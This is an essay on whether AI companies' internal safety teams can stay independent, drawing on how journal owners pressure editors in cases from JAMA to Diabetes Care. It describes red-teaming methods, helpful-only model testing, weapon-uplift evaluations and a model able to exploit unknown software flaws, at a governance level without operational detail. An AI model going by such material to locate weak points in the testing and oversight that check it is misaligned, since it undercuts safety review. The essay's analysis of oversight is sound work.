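# Can AI companies keep their own safety teams independent? What journal owners' control of editors shows

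## What do journal editors and AI safety teams do, and what would make them independent?

A journal editor and a safety tester at an AI company both work for an organisation that may dislike what they find. Can they judge fairly when their employer would prefer a different conclusion?

Scholarly journals publish researchers' results after other experts have examined them. Each journal has an owner, usually a learned society or a publishing company, which appoints the editor and can dismiss them. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI employ internal safety teams, which test the company's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and assess the safeguards around them. The company pays these teams, controls which systems they can examine and decides what happens to their results. In both cases, the organisation that employs the people making the judgements also has a stake in what they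 conclude. Journals have dealt with this conflict of interest for far longer, and editors' associations have written guidance on how to handle it.

### Who does what at a journal

Suppose a society of surgeons owns a medical journal, and researchers send the journal a trial in which a common operation helped patients no more than physiotherapy did. Many of the society's members earn their living from that operation.

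The researchers are the authors, and the society owns the journal. The society may also be the publisher, which handles production, sales and the website, or it may pay a commercial firm to do that work. Some publishing firms own their journals outright. The editor-in-chief is in charge of what the journal prints. The reviewers are specialists, mostly from outside the journal's staff, whom the editor asks to critique submitted papers.

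The manuscript goes first to the editor, who may reject it within days because the method is weak or the subject doesn't suit the journal. If it looks promising, the editor chooses reviewers, who report on its weaknesses and usually recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The authors answer the criticisms, and then the editor decides. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes the standard recommendations for medical journals. Under its *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a journal need not send a manuscript for review, and need not follow the reviewers' advice when it does. The editor can even reject a paper after accepting it if doubts arise about the integrity of the work. The editor should not let commercial interests influence the decision, or hold it against a study that its result is negative or challenges accepted opinion.

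The owner should know nothing about this while it goes on. ICMJE wants editors to tell only the authors and reviewers that a manuscript has arrived. *Relations between Editors and Publishers, Sponsoring Societies, or Journal Owners*, from the Council of Science Editors, a professional association, advises editors and owners to agree on which manuscripts, reviews and minutes the owner may not see. So the surgeons may well learn about the trial only when they open the journal.

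The general principle behind these rules is editorial freedom. ICMJE's *Journal Owners and Editorial Freedom* adopts the World Association of Medical Editors' definition, which gives an editor-in-chief full authority over the journal's entire editorial content and when it appears. Timing matters because if the society could hold the trial back until health insurers had settled next year's payments for the operation, it would get much of the benefit of suppressing it. Owners should also stay out of decisions on individual articles, and ICMJE counts it as interference even when an owner only creates an environment that strongly influences those decisions. The Council of Science Editors prefers the term "editorial independence" and means much the same by it, but adds that the editor is also accountable for the content.

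The Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* lists many parties to whom editors are accountable, including the journal's owner, its readers, the scientific community and the public as a whole.

All of this describes how journals ought to work, but these associations cannot force an owner to comply. An owner who chooses the editor can also influence the journal without intervening in decisions about individual manuscripts.

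### What an internal safety team does

An editor mostly judges other people's findings, while a safety team has to produce its own by testing models, usually starting before the company has finished training them.

Anthropic's testers examine several snapshots of a model taken at different points in its training. They include a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards so that it will answer harmful requests, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses may still know a great deal about them, and a test that records only the refusal will underestimate the danger. In some tests, software sets the model a task and scores the answer. In others, called uplift trials, people attempt a difficult task with the model's help, and the testers estimate how much the model helped. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, staff also check before each release how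 a model handles topics such as self-harm and whether its answers show bias.

Red teams deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Companies define red teaming differently. Anthropic, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), used the term for adversarial testing in general. OpenAI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), used it only for stress-testing particular safeguards. OpenAI used a separate term, "subject-matter expert probing", for sessions in which specialists work with a model to see how much it would help a novice to, for example, make a biological weapon. Anthropic calls a similar exercise expert red teaming.

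The experts in such a session can disagree widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that specialists in biology and chemistry developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Somebody then has to reach a verdict from ratings like these and the automatic scores. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the scarce specialists whom a team would need to develop a new one.

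The company's safety framework determines what happens after such a verdict. This is its written policy on which risks it tests for, what the results lead to and who decides. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes itself as voluntary, but some laws now build on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among these laws.

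Under Anthropic's policy, in-house experts assess a model's risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about the model. Other companies make this decision differently, though executives also have a large part in it at OpenAI.

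The public sees the end of this process in a system card, the report that a company publishes with a model to describe its safety tests and their results. Anthropic also publishes a "risk report" every three to six months, which covers all its current models together. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long. About 40 of those pages cover how well the models do at tasks such as coding, mathematics and office work, so the card is partly a product description. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside testers also contribute, and the company has some influence over how their results appear. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says that it wrote the first draft of its summary for the card of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR approved the final text.

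### From a test result to a release

The clearest example of a finding that shaped a release comes from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was training a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs suggested that it would be unusually capable, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely, in case it damaged internal systems. Further testing showed that the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers could use that ability to break in, as well as defenders to find and repair flaws. Anthropic decided to give the model to a small number of partners, mainly for defensive work, rather than put it on general sale.

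The testers had a striking result, but according to a footnote in the system card, the safety framework did not require the company to restrict the model in response. The company chose to do so, and could presumably have chosen otherwise without breaking its own rules.

Such restrictions have since become routine at Anthropic. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

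### Three kinds of independence

The Mythos Preview case involved three separate acts: reaching a finding, deciding what to do about it, and publishing an account. A person can be free to do one of these and have no say in the others. People who ask whether a safety team is "independent" often don't distinguish between them, which makes the question needlessly hard to answer.

**Freedom to reach a finding** means that people can choose what to examine, have enough time and access to examine it, and write down their conclusions without having to soften them. For the journal editor with the surgical trial, it means choosing reviewers for their expertise and judging the trial on its methods. For a safety team, it means choosing the tests, having access to a model without its safeguards and, most importantly, interpreting the results.

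Interpretation matters so much because the scores often don't settle the question. In one test for Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between current models and because the targets were simulated people. That may well be right, but it is a judgement call made by people who work for the company that wanted to release the model. Such calls are probably becoming more common. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that the model had outgrown many of its most objective tests. The company therefore relied more on noisy trends and on reports from its own staff, which it called inherently subjective.

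**Freedom to publish a finding** means that people can make it public in their own words, at a time they choose, without the owner's permission. An editor should have this freedom in full. The Council of Science Editors recommends that journals regularly print a notice that their contents do not represent the owner's opinion. Readers should not take the published trial for the surgeons' official view of the operation.

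A system card, by contrast, is the company's statement about its own product, even if the safety team wrote the first draft. The company also decides what to leave out. Anthropic allows redactions in its risk reports to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, protect privacy and avoid helping people who might cause harm. It commits to disclosing that each redaction exists. Some of these reasons are hard to object to, since publishing a full account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous. But under this arrangement, a safety team has no more right to publish than any other department.

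**Authority to decide what follows** from a finding is the power to act on it. For an editor, this is nearly the same as the freedom to publish, because an editor acts on the judgment that a paper is sound by publishing it. The editor can also demand changes or reject the paper, but this authority covers only what the journal publishes, so an editor who publishes a surgical trial cannot stop any surgeon from operating.

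The equivalent for a safety team would be the power to decide whether the company releases a model, to whom and with which safeguards. That is much more power than any editor has, because it extends to the company's main business. Safety teams do not normally have it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

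So an editor normally has all three kinds over the journal's content, while a safety team may have only the freedom to reach a finding, and even that freedom can be partial. Anthropic's experts draft the risk assessment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer determine whether it is adequate, so the experts' conclusion becomes the company's only if those two accept it.

It also matters which kind of independence is missing. A team that could publish without permission but had no say over releases would still have some influence, because executives who overrode its findings would have to do so publicly. A team that could block a release but not publish might stop a dangerous model, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was judging well or had quietly lowered its standards. If a team can do neither, its findings change a release only when the executives who read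 them choose to act, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview.

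## How can an owner shape findings without overruling any of them?

Overruling a finding is conspicuous. If the society of surgeons ordered its editor to reject the trial that embarrassed its members, the editor could resign and tell the newspapers why. The society has less risky options, most of which it could use years before anyone ran the trial. It could appoint an editor who thinks surgeons get an unfair press, or keep the journal so short of staff that it handles complicated trials badly.

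*Editorial Independence in the Electronic Age* (Hoey, 2008) separates these quieter methods from the open clashes. Hoey had lost the editorship of the Canadian Medical Association's journal, so the paper gives the view of an editor who lost such a clash. Hoey's "theoretical" censorship starts with a political or moral objection to what the journal prints, and it tends to end with the owner sacking the editor. "Practical" censorship comes from the owner's commercial interests and goes on in the day-to-day work. Hoey's main example was advertising. Many association journals depended on advertisements aimed at doctors in one country, who read the printed edition. The web had brought these journals a much larger international readership that earned them almost nothing. Owners therefore wanted short, practical items for the doctors at home, while editors wanted to serve the new readers. Hoey wrote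 that editors with costs to cover "must curtail their own editorial independence in the chase for money", which can happen without anyone rejecting an article.

### The owner's means

An owner probably shapes findings most by choosing who does the work. A society that owns a journal can pick an editor whose views it already knows. An AI company picks its testers and their managers, sets their pay and decides whom to promote.

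An owner can also remove people quietly. Many editors serve fixed terms, so an owner can let a contract lapse without accusing anyone. Elsevier, a large commercial publisher, let the editor-in-chief's contract lapse at the economics journal *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2026. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers retractions and disputes at journals, reported this in *Editors of economics journal resign after Elsevier doesn’t renew EIC’s contract* (2026). At an AI company, a manager can move an awkward tester to another project without anyone even losing a job.

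Rules about tenure may restrain an owner less than they appear to. Cumming (2026) tested one such rule in *Owning What Can Quit*. Cumming, a finance professor, was one of three editors whom Elsevier appointed to *Finance Research Letters* in 2014, and heard at the time that the company limited chief editors to ten years. The founding editor had to leave for that reason. But of 26 Elsevier editors who had served ten years or more at some point between 2010 and 2015, only eight left in that period, and Cumming found only one departure in which anyone had cited the limit. An owner that can choose when to enforce a limit has a reason available to remove any long-serving editor it wants to replace.

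An owner can use budgets and targets to influence findings indirectly, without mentioning any particular one. The most recent documented case concerns *Natural Language Semantics*, a linguistics journal. According to its editor-in-chief, Amy Rose Deal, the publisher Springer Nature demanded that the editors publish about 25% more papers a year, or it would merge the journal with another title. Retraction Watch's *Editors of semantics journal resign, launch new journal after publisher ‘ultimatum’* (2026) also reports the company's account, which is that a review lasting several months had led it to close the journal and that the editors' resignations had nothing to do with that decision. The company did not answer a question about the demand for more papers. The journal had averaged 12 articles a year, so the demand came to about three more. If the supply of good submissions stayed the same,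 the editors could meet it only by accepting papers they would otherwise have rejected.

An AI company sets its safety team's headcount and share of computing power. It could also set a target, such as the number of evaluations the team completes before each launch. Automated tests are much quicker to run than uplift trials, so a team trying to meet the target would come to favour them, even if uplift trials revealed more about the danger.

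Owners can also limit which questions people get to ask. A journal's owner might redefine the journal's scope or drop a planned issue. Editors of the *Journal of Architectural Education* quit in 2025 after the parent association cancelled a forthcoming themed issue, according to Retraction Watch's list of mass resignations. Outside researchers can send their manuscripts to another journal, but a safety team can examine only what its employer gives it access to. If the company withheld the helpful-only version of its model, the testers could truthfully report that the model refused every request for help with a weapon. They would not have learned whether it was able to help, so the company would have no finding on that question to suppress.

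Time is a similar constraint. *After resigning en masse math journal editors launch new publication* (Retraction Watch, 2023) quotes an email to an editor of the *Journal of Geometric Mechanics* in which the publisher set a target of 100 papers for the following year, with two months from submission to publication. Its staff would need the board's feedback "in days, not weeks". Checking a mathematical proof line by line can easily take longer than that. *Who is to blame for a journal's recent glut of retractions?* (Ross, 2026) describes an Elsevier journal known as Stoten, which had retracted 161 papers, many over conflicts of interest or authors added late in the review. Ross asked whether editors who handle hundreds of papers a year can watch for such problems.

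For a safety team, the obvious deadline is the launch date, which the company chooses. A team that runs out of time will have confirmed fewer dangers, and if the company doesn't treat unconfirmed dangers as a reason to delay, a short deadline makes release more likely.

Finally, an owner can influence how a finding reaches the public. Davis and Müllner (2002), in *Editorial Independence at Medical Journals Owned by Professional Associations*, found that of 25 journals without their own media staff, 17 relied on the owner's. They worried that press officers want coverage more than accuracy and may play down a study's weaknesses. In a review they cited, only 23% of 127 press releases from seven prominent medical journals mentioned the study's limitations. An AI company could similarly report a worrying result correctly on page 140 of a system card and leave it out of the announcement that most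 people read.

### Silence without dismissals

An owner can use any of these means without intending to suppress anything and still have a large effect on what people report. Two examples show why, using invented numbers rather than estimates for any real organisation.

Suppose a tester has an unfavourable finding and is free, on paper, to publish it. Let *v* be the value that the tester places on publishing, including conscience and reputation as well as any good it might do. Let *p* be the chance that the company will dismiss the tester for it, and *L* the cost to the tester of losing the job. The tester publishes only if

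*v* > *p* × *L*

If *v* is 1 and *L* is 20, losing the job is twenty times as bad as publishing is good, and the tester will keep quiet whenever they put the chance of dismissal above 5%. At 4% the expected loss is 0.8, which is less than the 1 gained by publishing, but at 6% it is 1.2. If the whole team thinks this way, the company never has to dismiss anybody, and its personnel records look just like those of a company that welcomes bad news.

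The *p* in this formula is a belief, and the owner may not know what it is. One well-publicised dismissal at another company could push it from 4% to 6%. *L* also differs between people. A tester with a good offer elsewhere might have an *L* of 5 and would speak up at any risk below 20%. Similarly, Davis and Müllner thought that editors with a short term or no fixed term might avoid positions that conflict with the publisher's interests. They recommended terms of at least five years.

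A tester can also publish but write "inconclusive" where "concerning" would be more honest. This lowers the risk of publishing but gives up part of its value. Such self-censorship is even harder to spot, because a report exists and its wording may be defensible.

A mass resignation by colleagues probably won't win a dismissed editor's job back. Cumming coded all 57 mass resignations on Retraction Watch's list, which runs from 2015 to 2026. In 19 of them, the owner had removed editors, replaced them or declined to renew their contracts, and no owner reversed such a decision after the resignations. Three owners in the other 38 cases changed course, each time over individual papers. But a list of resignations is bound to omit most cases in which the owner backed down early. In 2018, for instance, the publisher Wiley planned to appoint new chief editors at the *European Law Journal* without consulting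 the board. The board protested, and Wiley dropped the plan before anyone had resigned. The list also depends on press coverage, so Cumming's figures describe the disputes that became public.

### Changing who is in the room

The second illustration does not depend on fear. In a hypothetical safety team of 100 people, 50 are forthright and report 90% of the unfavourable findings they come across. The other 50 are cautious and report 40%. The team as a whole reports 65%.

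Each year, 20% of the forthright people leave, but only 5% of the cautious people do. Some of those who leave may have lost their jobs, while others were passed over for promotion or got tired of arguing. The company replaces everyone who leaves and hires without bias, so half the replacements are of each kind. In the first year, ten forthright people and two or three cautious ones leave. About six of each arrive, so the forthright group shrinks by roughly four.

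This continues until 20 forthright people remain. Each year from then on, four of them leave (20% of 20), and so do four of the 80 cautious people (5% of 80). The eight new arrivals include four of each kind, so the mix stays the same. The team now reports 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of unfavourable findings, although nobody has changed their mind or withheld anything they would once have reported.

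The change is slow enough to miss. After five years, the forthright group still makes up about 35% of the team, and the average has fallen from 65% to about 58%. Biased hiring would make the decline steeper. If only 30% of the replacements were forthright, the group would end up at about 10% of the team and the average at about 45%.

Real people don't come in two fixed types, and they learn from those around them. That could reduce independence if newcomers copy the cautious majority, or increase it if they follow a few respected colleagues instead. But the arithmetic still shows why a low dismissal rate is weak evidence of independence. It matters more whether the people who leave differ from those who stay.

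### What editors say about their freedom

Some measurements exist for journals, but they are limited. The best-known survey is Davis and Müllner's. In May 1999, four months after the American Medical Association dismissed the editor of its journal *JAMA*, they began sending a 31-item questionnaire to the editors of 34 medical journals with non-profit owners. Ten of the journals belonged to the ICMJE, and the other 24 were prominent specialist titles. All but one of the editors replied.

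Of the 33 editors, 23 (70%) rated their journal's editorial independence in recent years at 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, and nobody who answered gave less than 8. Yet 42% reported at least some pressure over content from the association's leadership, 39% from ordinary members and 30% from senior staff. Most of it was mild. The median score for each source was 1, meaning no pressure, though at least one editor scored the leadership as high as 8. Fourteen editors reported pressure from the leadership, but only ten gave an independence score below 10 or no score at all, so at least four felt pressure and still considered their journal completely independent. This is possible because an editor can listen to a complaint and ignore it.

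The survey also found that the association's board could dismiss the editor at 18 of the 33 journals. Twenty editors had no control over their journal's surplus income, and only 19 journals had a written policy that guaranteed editorial independence.

Davis and Müllner acknowledged that their sample was small, favoured prestigious journals and left out commercially owned ones. Both worked for the *BMJ* at the time, and Davis had held senior positions in the American Medical Association. The owners of the *BMJ*'s and the association's journals owned or co-owned eight of the journals in the sample.

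The larger difficulty is that every respondent still had the job, so the survey missed editors whom owners had already pushed out and candidates whom they had decided not to appoint. Davis and Müllner acknowledged that owners may hire people who "toe the line", and that editors may have less freedom than they think if they have never tested it on a controversial subject. An editor who shares the owner's outlook may never want to print anything the owner would mind, and can honestly answer 10 out of 10. A survey of the invented safety team after twenty years could find everyone content even though about half of the unfavourable findings went unreported.

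An editor also cannot report on a manuscript that never arrived. If researchers expect a society's journal to be unreceptive to their trial, they may send it somewhere else without the editor knowing.

### What the money shows

Researchers can also measure incentives instead of asking people how they feel. In *Conflicts of Interest at Medical Journals*, Lundh, Barbateskovic and colleagues (2010) examined 1,353 randomised trials in six leading general medical journals, about half from 1996–1997 and half from 2005–2006. They compared trials with and without industry support, and examined how much those trials contributed to each journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent papers, often treated as a measure of prestige.

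In the later period, industry-supported trials were cited about 1.7 to 2.3 times as often as other trials, depending on the journal. Excluding every trial with full or partial industry support would have lowered the impact factor of *The New England Journal of Medicine* by 15%, but the *BMJ*'s by only 1%. Drug companies also buy printed copies of favourable articles, called reprints, to hand out to doctors. Reprints brought in 41% of *The Lancet*'s income and 3% of the *BMJ*'s.

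So some journals had a strong reason to like industry trials, but Lundh and colleagues said they could not tell whether this affected which trials the journals accepted. *The New England Journal of Medicine* may have printed many such trials simply because a journal with its prestige receives many. The trend over the decade doesn't settle the question either. The share of trials with industry support alone fell at five of the journals and held steady at the sixth, but the share with mixed funding rose from 25% to 36% at *The Lancet* and from 34% to 46% at *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

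In *Editors, Publishers, Impact Factors, and Reprint Income*, a commentary on the study, Marcovitch (2010) recalled hearing editors support a paper at a selection meeting by saying it was likely to be well cited. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests how a journal's incentive can enter an editor's argument for a particular paper, which the statistics can't show.

### Do volume targets lower the bar?

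Targets for the number of papers should give a cleaner test, because the owner sets them. Pressure to publish more was the main trigger in seven of Cumming's 57 mass resignations. In one of the best-documented cases, Wiley wanted *The Journal of Political Philosophy* to publish 34 articles in 2026, up from 24 in 2022, according to an account in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* relayed by Journalology, a newsletter about scholarly publishing.

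The owner's motive is also easy to see where authors pay a fee for each published paper. Cumming's *The Revenue of Finance Journals* (2025) used 16 other finance journals to estimate how much Elsevier gained by linking ten of its journals in a network from 2019. By 2025 the network had brought in roughly $36 million in extra fees, about 89% of it from publishing more papers and the rest from charging more for each.

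Cumming's study of *Finance Research Letters* is the closest look at a single journal. After Elsevier replaced the founding editor, the journal's output rose about 3.8-fold relative to 15 comparison journals between 2015 and 2018, a larger change than at any of the 15. In their plan, which Cumming helped write, the new editors made a great increase in submissions their central aim and described it as a high priority for Elsevier. The plan also changed the rule for accepting papers. If a reviewer could briefly describe a paper's shortcomings, the journal would accept it on condition that the authors fixed them, and it would reject the rest. This is about the closest recorded case to a volume goal and a new acceptance rule being introduced together.

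This is only one journal, and its output had already doubled in 2014, the founding editor's last year. Cumming has also since been in a dispute with Elsevier over another matter. Citations per paper did not change significantly, so they give no sign that the additional papers were worse, although Cumming doubts that citation counts capture quality here. At the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, where Elsevier also installed a new editor, output did not detectably change. Changing the editor therefore doesn't seem to be enough to raise output if the owner has no plan for growth.

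Other evidence suggests that standards aren't falling. *Asking the harder question*, from CAUL, a council of university librarians in Australasia, reports that publishers' acceptance rates have fallen over the past decade even as they publish more. At one publisher, submissions grew by 12% a year and published articles by 7%. These are the publishers' own figures, and a lower acceptance rate doesn't prove a higher standard, because the additional submissions may be weaker. But they show that a journal can grow a lot without accepting a larger share of what it receives.

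Studies of journals that switched to open access, where articles are free to read and authors often pay to publish, are also inconclusive. In *What happens when a journal converts to Open Access?* (2021), one group of journals went from an average of 80 articles a year to 98 within four years of switching, but its output had generally been growing already. *Do journals flipping to Gold Open Access show an OA Citation or Publication Advantage?* (2020) compared journals that switched with similar ones that had not and found no statistically significant difference in growth.

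These studies measure how free editors feel, how much money is at stake or how many papers come out, but none isolates the effect of an owner's pressure on an editor's decisions. To isolate it, a researcher would need to know which papers an editor would have accepted under a different owner or without the target. That would take the rejected manuscripts and reviewers' reports from before and after the change of owner or target, which journals and their publishers keep confidential. Even much less sensitive information is hard to get. When Lundh and colleagues asked six journals what share of their income came from reprints and advertising, only two supplied the figures.

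## What happened when journal owners clashed with their editors?

An open clash can reveal more than a survey about how an owner pressures editors, because both sides have to explain themselves in public. The disputes below are among the best documented, so they show how clashes unfold but not how often they happen.

### Two American editors in 1999

In January 1999 the US Senate was trying President Bill Clinton on charges that depended partly on what counts as "sexual relations". George Lundberg, who had edited *JAMA* for 17 years, published a short paper relevant to that question in the 20 January issue. Researchers had asked 599 students at a Midwestern university in 1991 which acts they would count as having "had sex", and 59% said that oral sex did not qualify.

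The American Medical Association, which owns *JAMA*, dismissed Lundberg on 15 January. Its chief executive said that Lundberg had dragged the journal into a political debate that had nothing to do with science or medicine, and that his own confidence in Lundberg had been falling for some time. Critics replied that choosing topical papers is part of an editor's job, and that the association was punishing Lundberg for embarrassing it politically. *Edit at your own risk*, McCook's short history of such dismissals, also links Lundberg's removal to the sex survey. The journal continued under a new editor, and the association set up a committee to stand between itself and future editors.

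Jerome Kassirer lost the editorship of *The New England Journal of Medicine* in the same year, though he and the owner had not quarrelled over a paper. The Massachusetts Medical Society, which owned the journal, wanted to put the journal's name on other products. Kassirer objected that the journal had nothing to do with those products. He also opposed moving the journal's offices from a Harvard library into the society's new building, because he thought the two organisations should stay apart.

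The society said that it was not renewing Kassirer's contract, which hardly explains its decision. Critics called it a firing and blamed the dispute over the journal's name. Readers trust that name because they believe an editor has checked whatever appears under it. If the society could put the name on material the editor had never seen, it could benefit from readers' trust in the editor's judgement without consulting the editor. The journal carried on under an interim editor and kept its standing.

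### The *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, 2006

The fullest record of such a clash comes from Canada. In late 2005, reporters for the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* (*CMAJ*) asked 13 women to buy Plan B, an emergency contraceptive pill that pharmacies had recently begun to sell without a prescription, and to describe what happened. Pharmacists asked the women private questions, following the Canadian Pharmacists Association's guidelines. The association heard about the investigation and complained to the journal's owner, the Canadian Medical Association, that the work was research rather than journalism and should have had ethical approval.

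*Sackings at the Canadian Medical Association Journal and editorial independence* (Van Der Weyden, 2006) reports that the medical association's executives told the editor-in-chief, John Hoey, to pull the article. Hoey published it without the details of the personal questions. In December the journal disclosed the interference in an editorial, and Hoey asked a committee of the editorial board to investigate. Kassirer, who had joined the board after losing his own editorship, chaired the committee.

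On Monday 20 February 2006, Graham Morris, who ran the subsidiary that published the journal, dismissed Hoey and the senior deputy editor, Anne Marie Todkill. Morris said that after ten years it was time for a "fresh approach". He told McCook, in *Canadian journal fires top editors*, that the dismissals had "no connection" with the Plan B article. By April the association's president was giving a different reason, "irreconcilable differences" between the editors and the publisher.

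Critics pointed out that Kassirer had sent his draft report, which condemned the interference, to the rest of the committee on the Friday before the dismissals. But he also told McCook that, as far as he knew, the association had never seen the report, so the report is weak evidence of a motive. The December editorial is better evidence, because the association almost certainly saw it.

On 7 February the journal's website carried a second article, a news story that criticised the new health minister's views on private health care. The story then disappeared from the site. Van Der Weyden reports that a milder version, closer to the association's own position, appeared on 22 February, two days after the dismissals.

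The association asked a deputy editor, Stephen Choi, to take over the journal, and Choi agreed on condition that it adopt ten principles of editorial independence. It refused, and he resigned. Several other editors left too. In March, 16 members of the editorial board resigned, leaving three or four, depending on the account. Payne reports in *CMAJ loses most of its Editorial Board* that they wrote a letter calling the association's efforts to protect the journal's independence "cosmetic". By then the association had found another acting editor and issued nine interim principles of its own. It also appointed a review panel under a former chief justice of Canada's Supreme Court.

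The journal recovered. The Plan B article had an effect even with parts removed. After privacy commissioners complained, the pharmacists' association told its members to stop collecting the information.

### Two quarrels over how to run the business

Alan Blum lost his job as editor of the *Medical Journal of Australia* in 1983, allegedly for giving too much space to the harms of tobacco. Stephen Leeder lost the same job in 2015 after objecting to a plan by the Australian Medical Association's publishing company to outsource the journal's production to Elsevier. The company defended the plan on commercial grounds, while Leeder's supporters said he had lost his job for opposing it. Nearly all of the journal's editorial advisory committee resigned, which Retraction Watch attributes to opposition to the Elsevier deal. The journal continued under a new editor.

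Robert Goodin, the founding editor of *The Journal of Political Philosophy*, resisted Wiley's demands for more articles, and Wiley removed him in 2023. Wiley's wish for growth explains these demands better than it explains why Wiley removed him. Critics thought Goodin had lost his job for protecting the journal's standards. Many political philosophers refused to write or review for the journal afterwards, and Goodin started another, *Political Philosophy*, with a non-profit publisher.

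Neither dispute was about a particular finding, so an owner might argue that editorial freedom wasn't at issue. This seems more plausible in Leeder's case, because a society has to be able to choose who produces its journal, as long as the contractor stays out of decisions about papers. A target for the number of articles is different because it can affect which papers the editor accepts.

### *Diabetes Care*, 2026

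The strongest recent case, though also the least settled, began in April 2026, when *Diabetes Care*, the main journal of the American Diabetes Association, published an editorial attacking the Trump administration's treatment of medical research. On 5 June, its editor-in-chief, Steven Kahn, and four other scientists were handing out copies at the association's annual meeting in New Orleans when security staff and men in police uniforms walked them out.

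The journal had already accepted an editorial and six opinion pieces about the incident when the association's leaders blocked them on 9 July, according to the *Notice of Boycott of the American Diabetes Association* (2026). The deputy editors then posted the articles on a public server for unreviewed papers. Ars Technica's *Troubling new details emerge on diabetes ouster controversy* (2026) counts seven opinion pieces, and reports that the association had seen them in advance and been invited to publish a reply alongside them. The association could therefore have given readers its side without blocking the articles.

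The association's explanation of the removals changed several times. At first it said that, as a charity, it could not let its meeting become political. In a *BMJ* editorial, *The case of the American Diabetes Association*, Abbasi (2026) wrote that this "rang hollow" because the association had invited members of the administration to speak. The chief executive apologised to the five by name, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Recent actions and updates*. On 1 September the American Diabetes Association (2026) announced that its audit and governance committee had finished a review. The association said that the five had broken the code of conduct by disrupting the event, and that the content of their handouts was irrelevant.

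Five days later the association retreated from that too. The committee had told the board that its first findings left out some of the interviews and that further findings might correct them, according to the American Diabetes Association's *ADA Board to Receive Additional Information from the Audit and Governance Committee* (2026). Both September statements concern the removals, and neither explains why the association blocked the articles. Blocking them was the clearer breach of editorial freedom, because an owner had stopped accepted work about its own conduct.

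Critics rejected the disruption charge, citing video and witnesses, and pointed out that the committee answered to the board whose staff it was investigating. More than 400 people had joined a boycott by 11 September. Kahn, still editor-in-chief, said that the editors would do no editorial work until the dispute ended and that the journal would take no new submissions. The association said it was publishing as usual. *American Diabetes Association faces boycott following disputed investigation* (O'Sullivan, 2026) relays Kahn's account that the editors posted a notice to authors on the submission page and the association took it down. *Diabetes association turmoil roils journal as group tries to thwart boycott* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the site then displayed a banner saying the journal was still reviewing all manuscripts.

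The dispute spread to the association's own management. Its president-elect had reportedly resigned in June. Its chief science and medical officer left in October, an ouster that *Kohler Resigns Amid ADA Debacle* (Anderson, 2026) called "mysterious". *Diabetes association VP resigns over response to editorial boycott* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that Christian Kohler, the executive in charge of the association's journals, resigned on 6 November after more than 20 years there, citing "profound disappointment" with how it had handled the affair. Kohler was the owner's publisher, not an editor, so the objections did not come only from editors.

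### When editors leave together

One editor who resigns is easy to replace. A whole board is harder, and it can also take its work elsewhere.

When editors leave, the owner keeps the journal's title, archive, website and submission system, while the editors keep their expertise and their contacts with authors and reviewers. Editors who found a rival journal usually resign at about the same time, so that the owner can't just promote one of them. They find a host, often a university library or a non-profit publisher, and ask authors and reviewers to follow them. The new journal then has to build a reputation. It has no impact factor until its papers have had time to collect citations, and a young researcher who needs well-known titles on a CV takes a risk by publishing there. Senior researchers face less risk and often move first.

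Hoey (2006), in *Editorial Independence and the Canadian Medical Association Journal*, reported that former board members and others planned to launch a general medical journal. Some of his former colleagues did so in 2007 with *Open Medicine*, which was free to read and independent of any medical association. It closed in 2014, while *CMAJ* is still publishing. A general medical journal is expensive to copy because it needs paid editors and, for work like the Plan B investigation, reporters.

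Rivals have done better in fields where a journal needs little more than good editors and a website. The editors of the linguistics journal *Lingua* left Elsevier in 2015 and founded *Glossa*, which quickly became an established journal. Elsevier kept *Lingua* going with new editors.

Sometimes the old journal closes. The editors who left *Natural Language Semantics* in April 2026 launched *Semantics of Natural Languages* in May, and Springer Nature is closing the original. The company told Retraction Watch that the review behind the closure had ended in early March. If that's right, it decided to close the journal before the editors resigned, so their resignations didn't cause the closure. The editor-in-chief said the deeper cause of the break was her team's belief in a kind of open access that commercial publishers won't provide. A mass resignation can therefore have motives that go well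 beyond the incident that triggered it.

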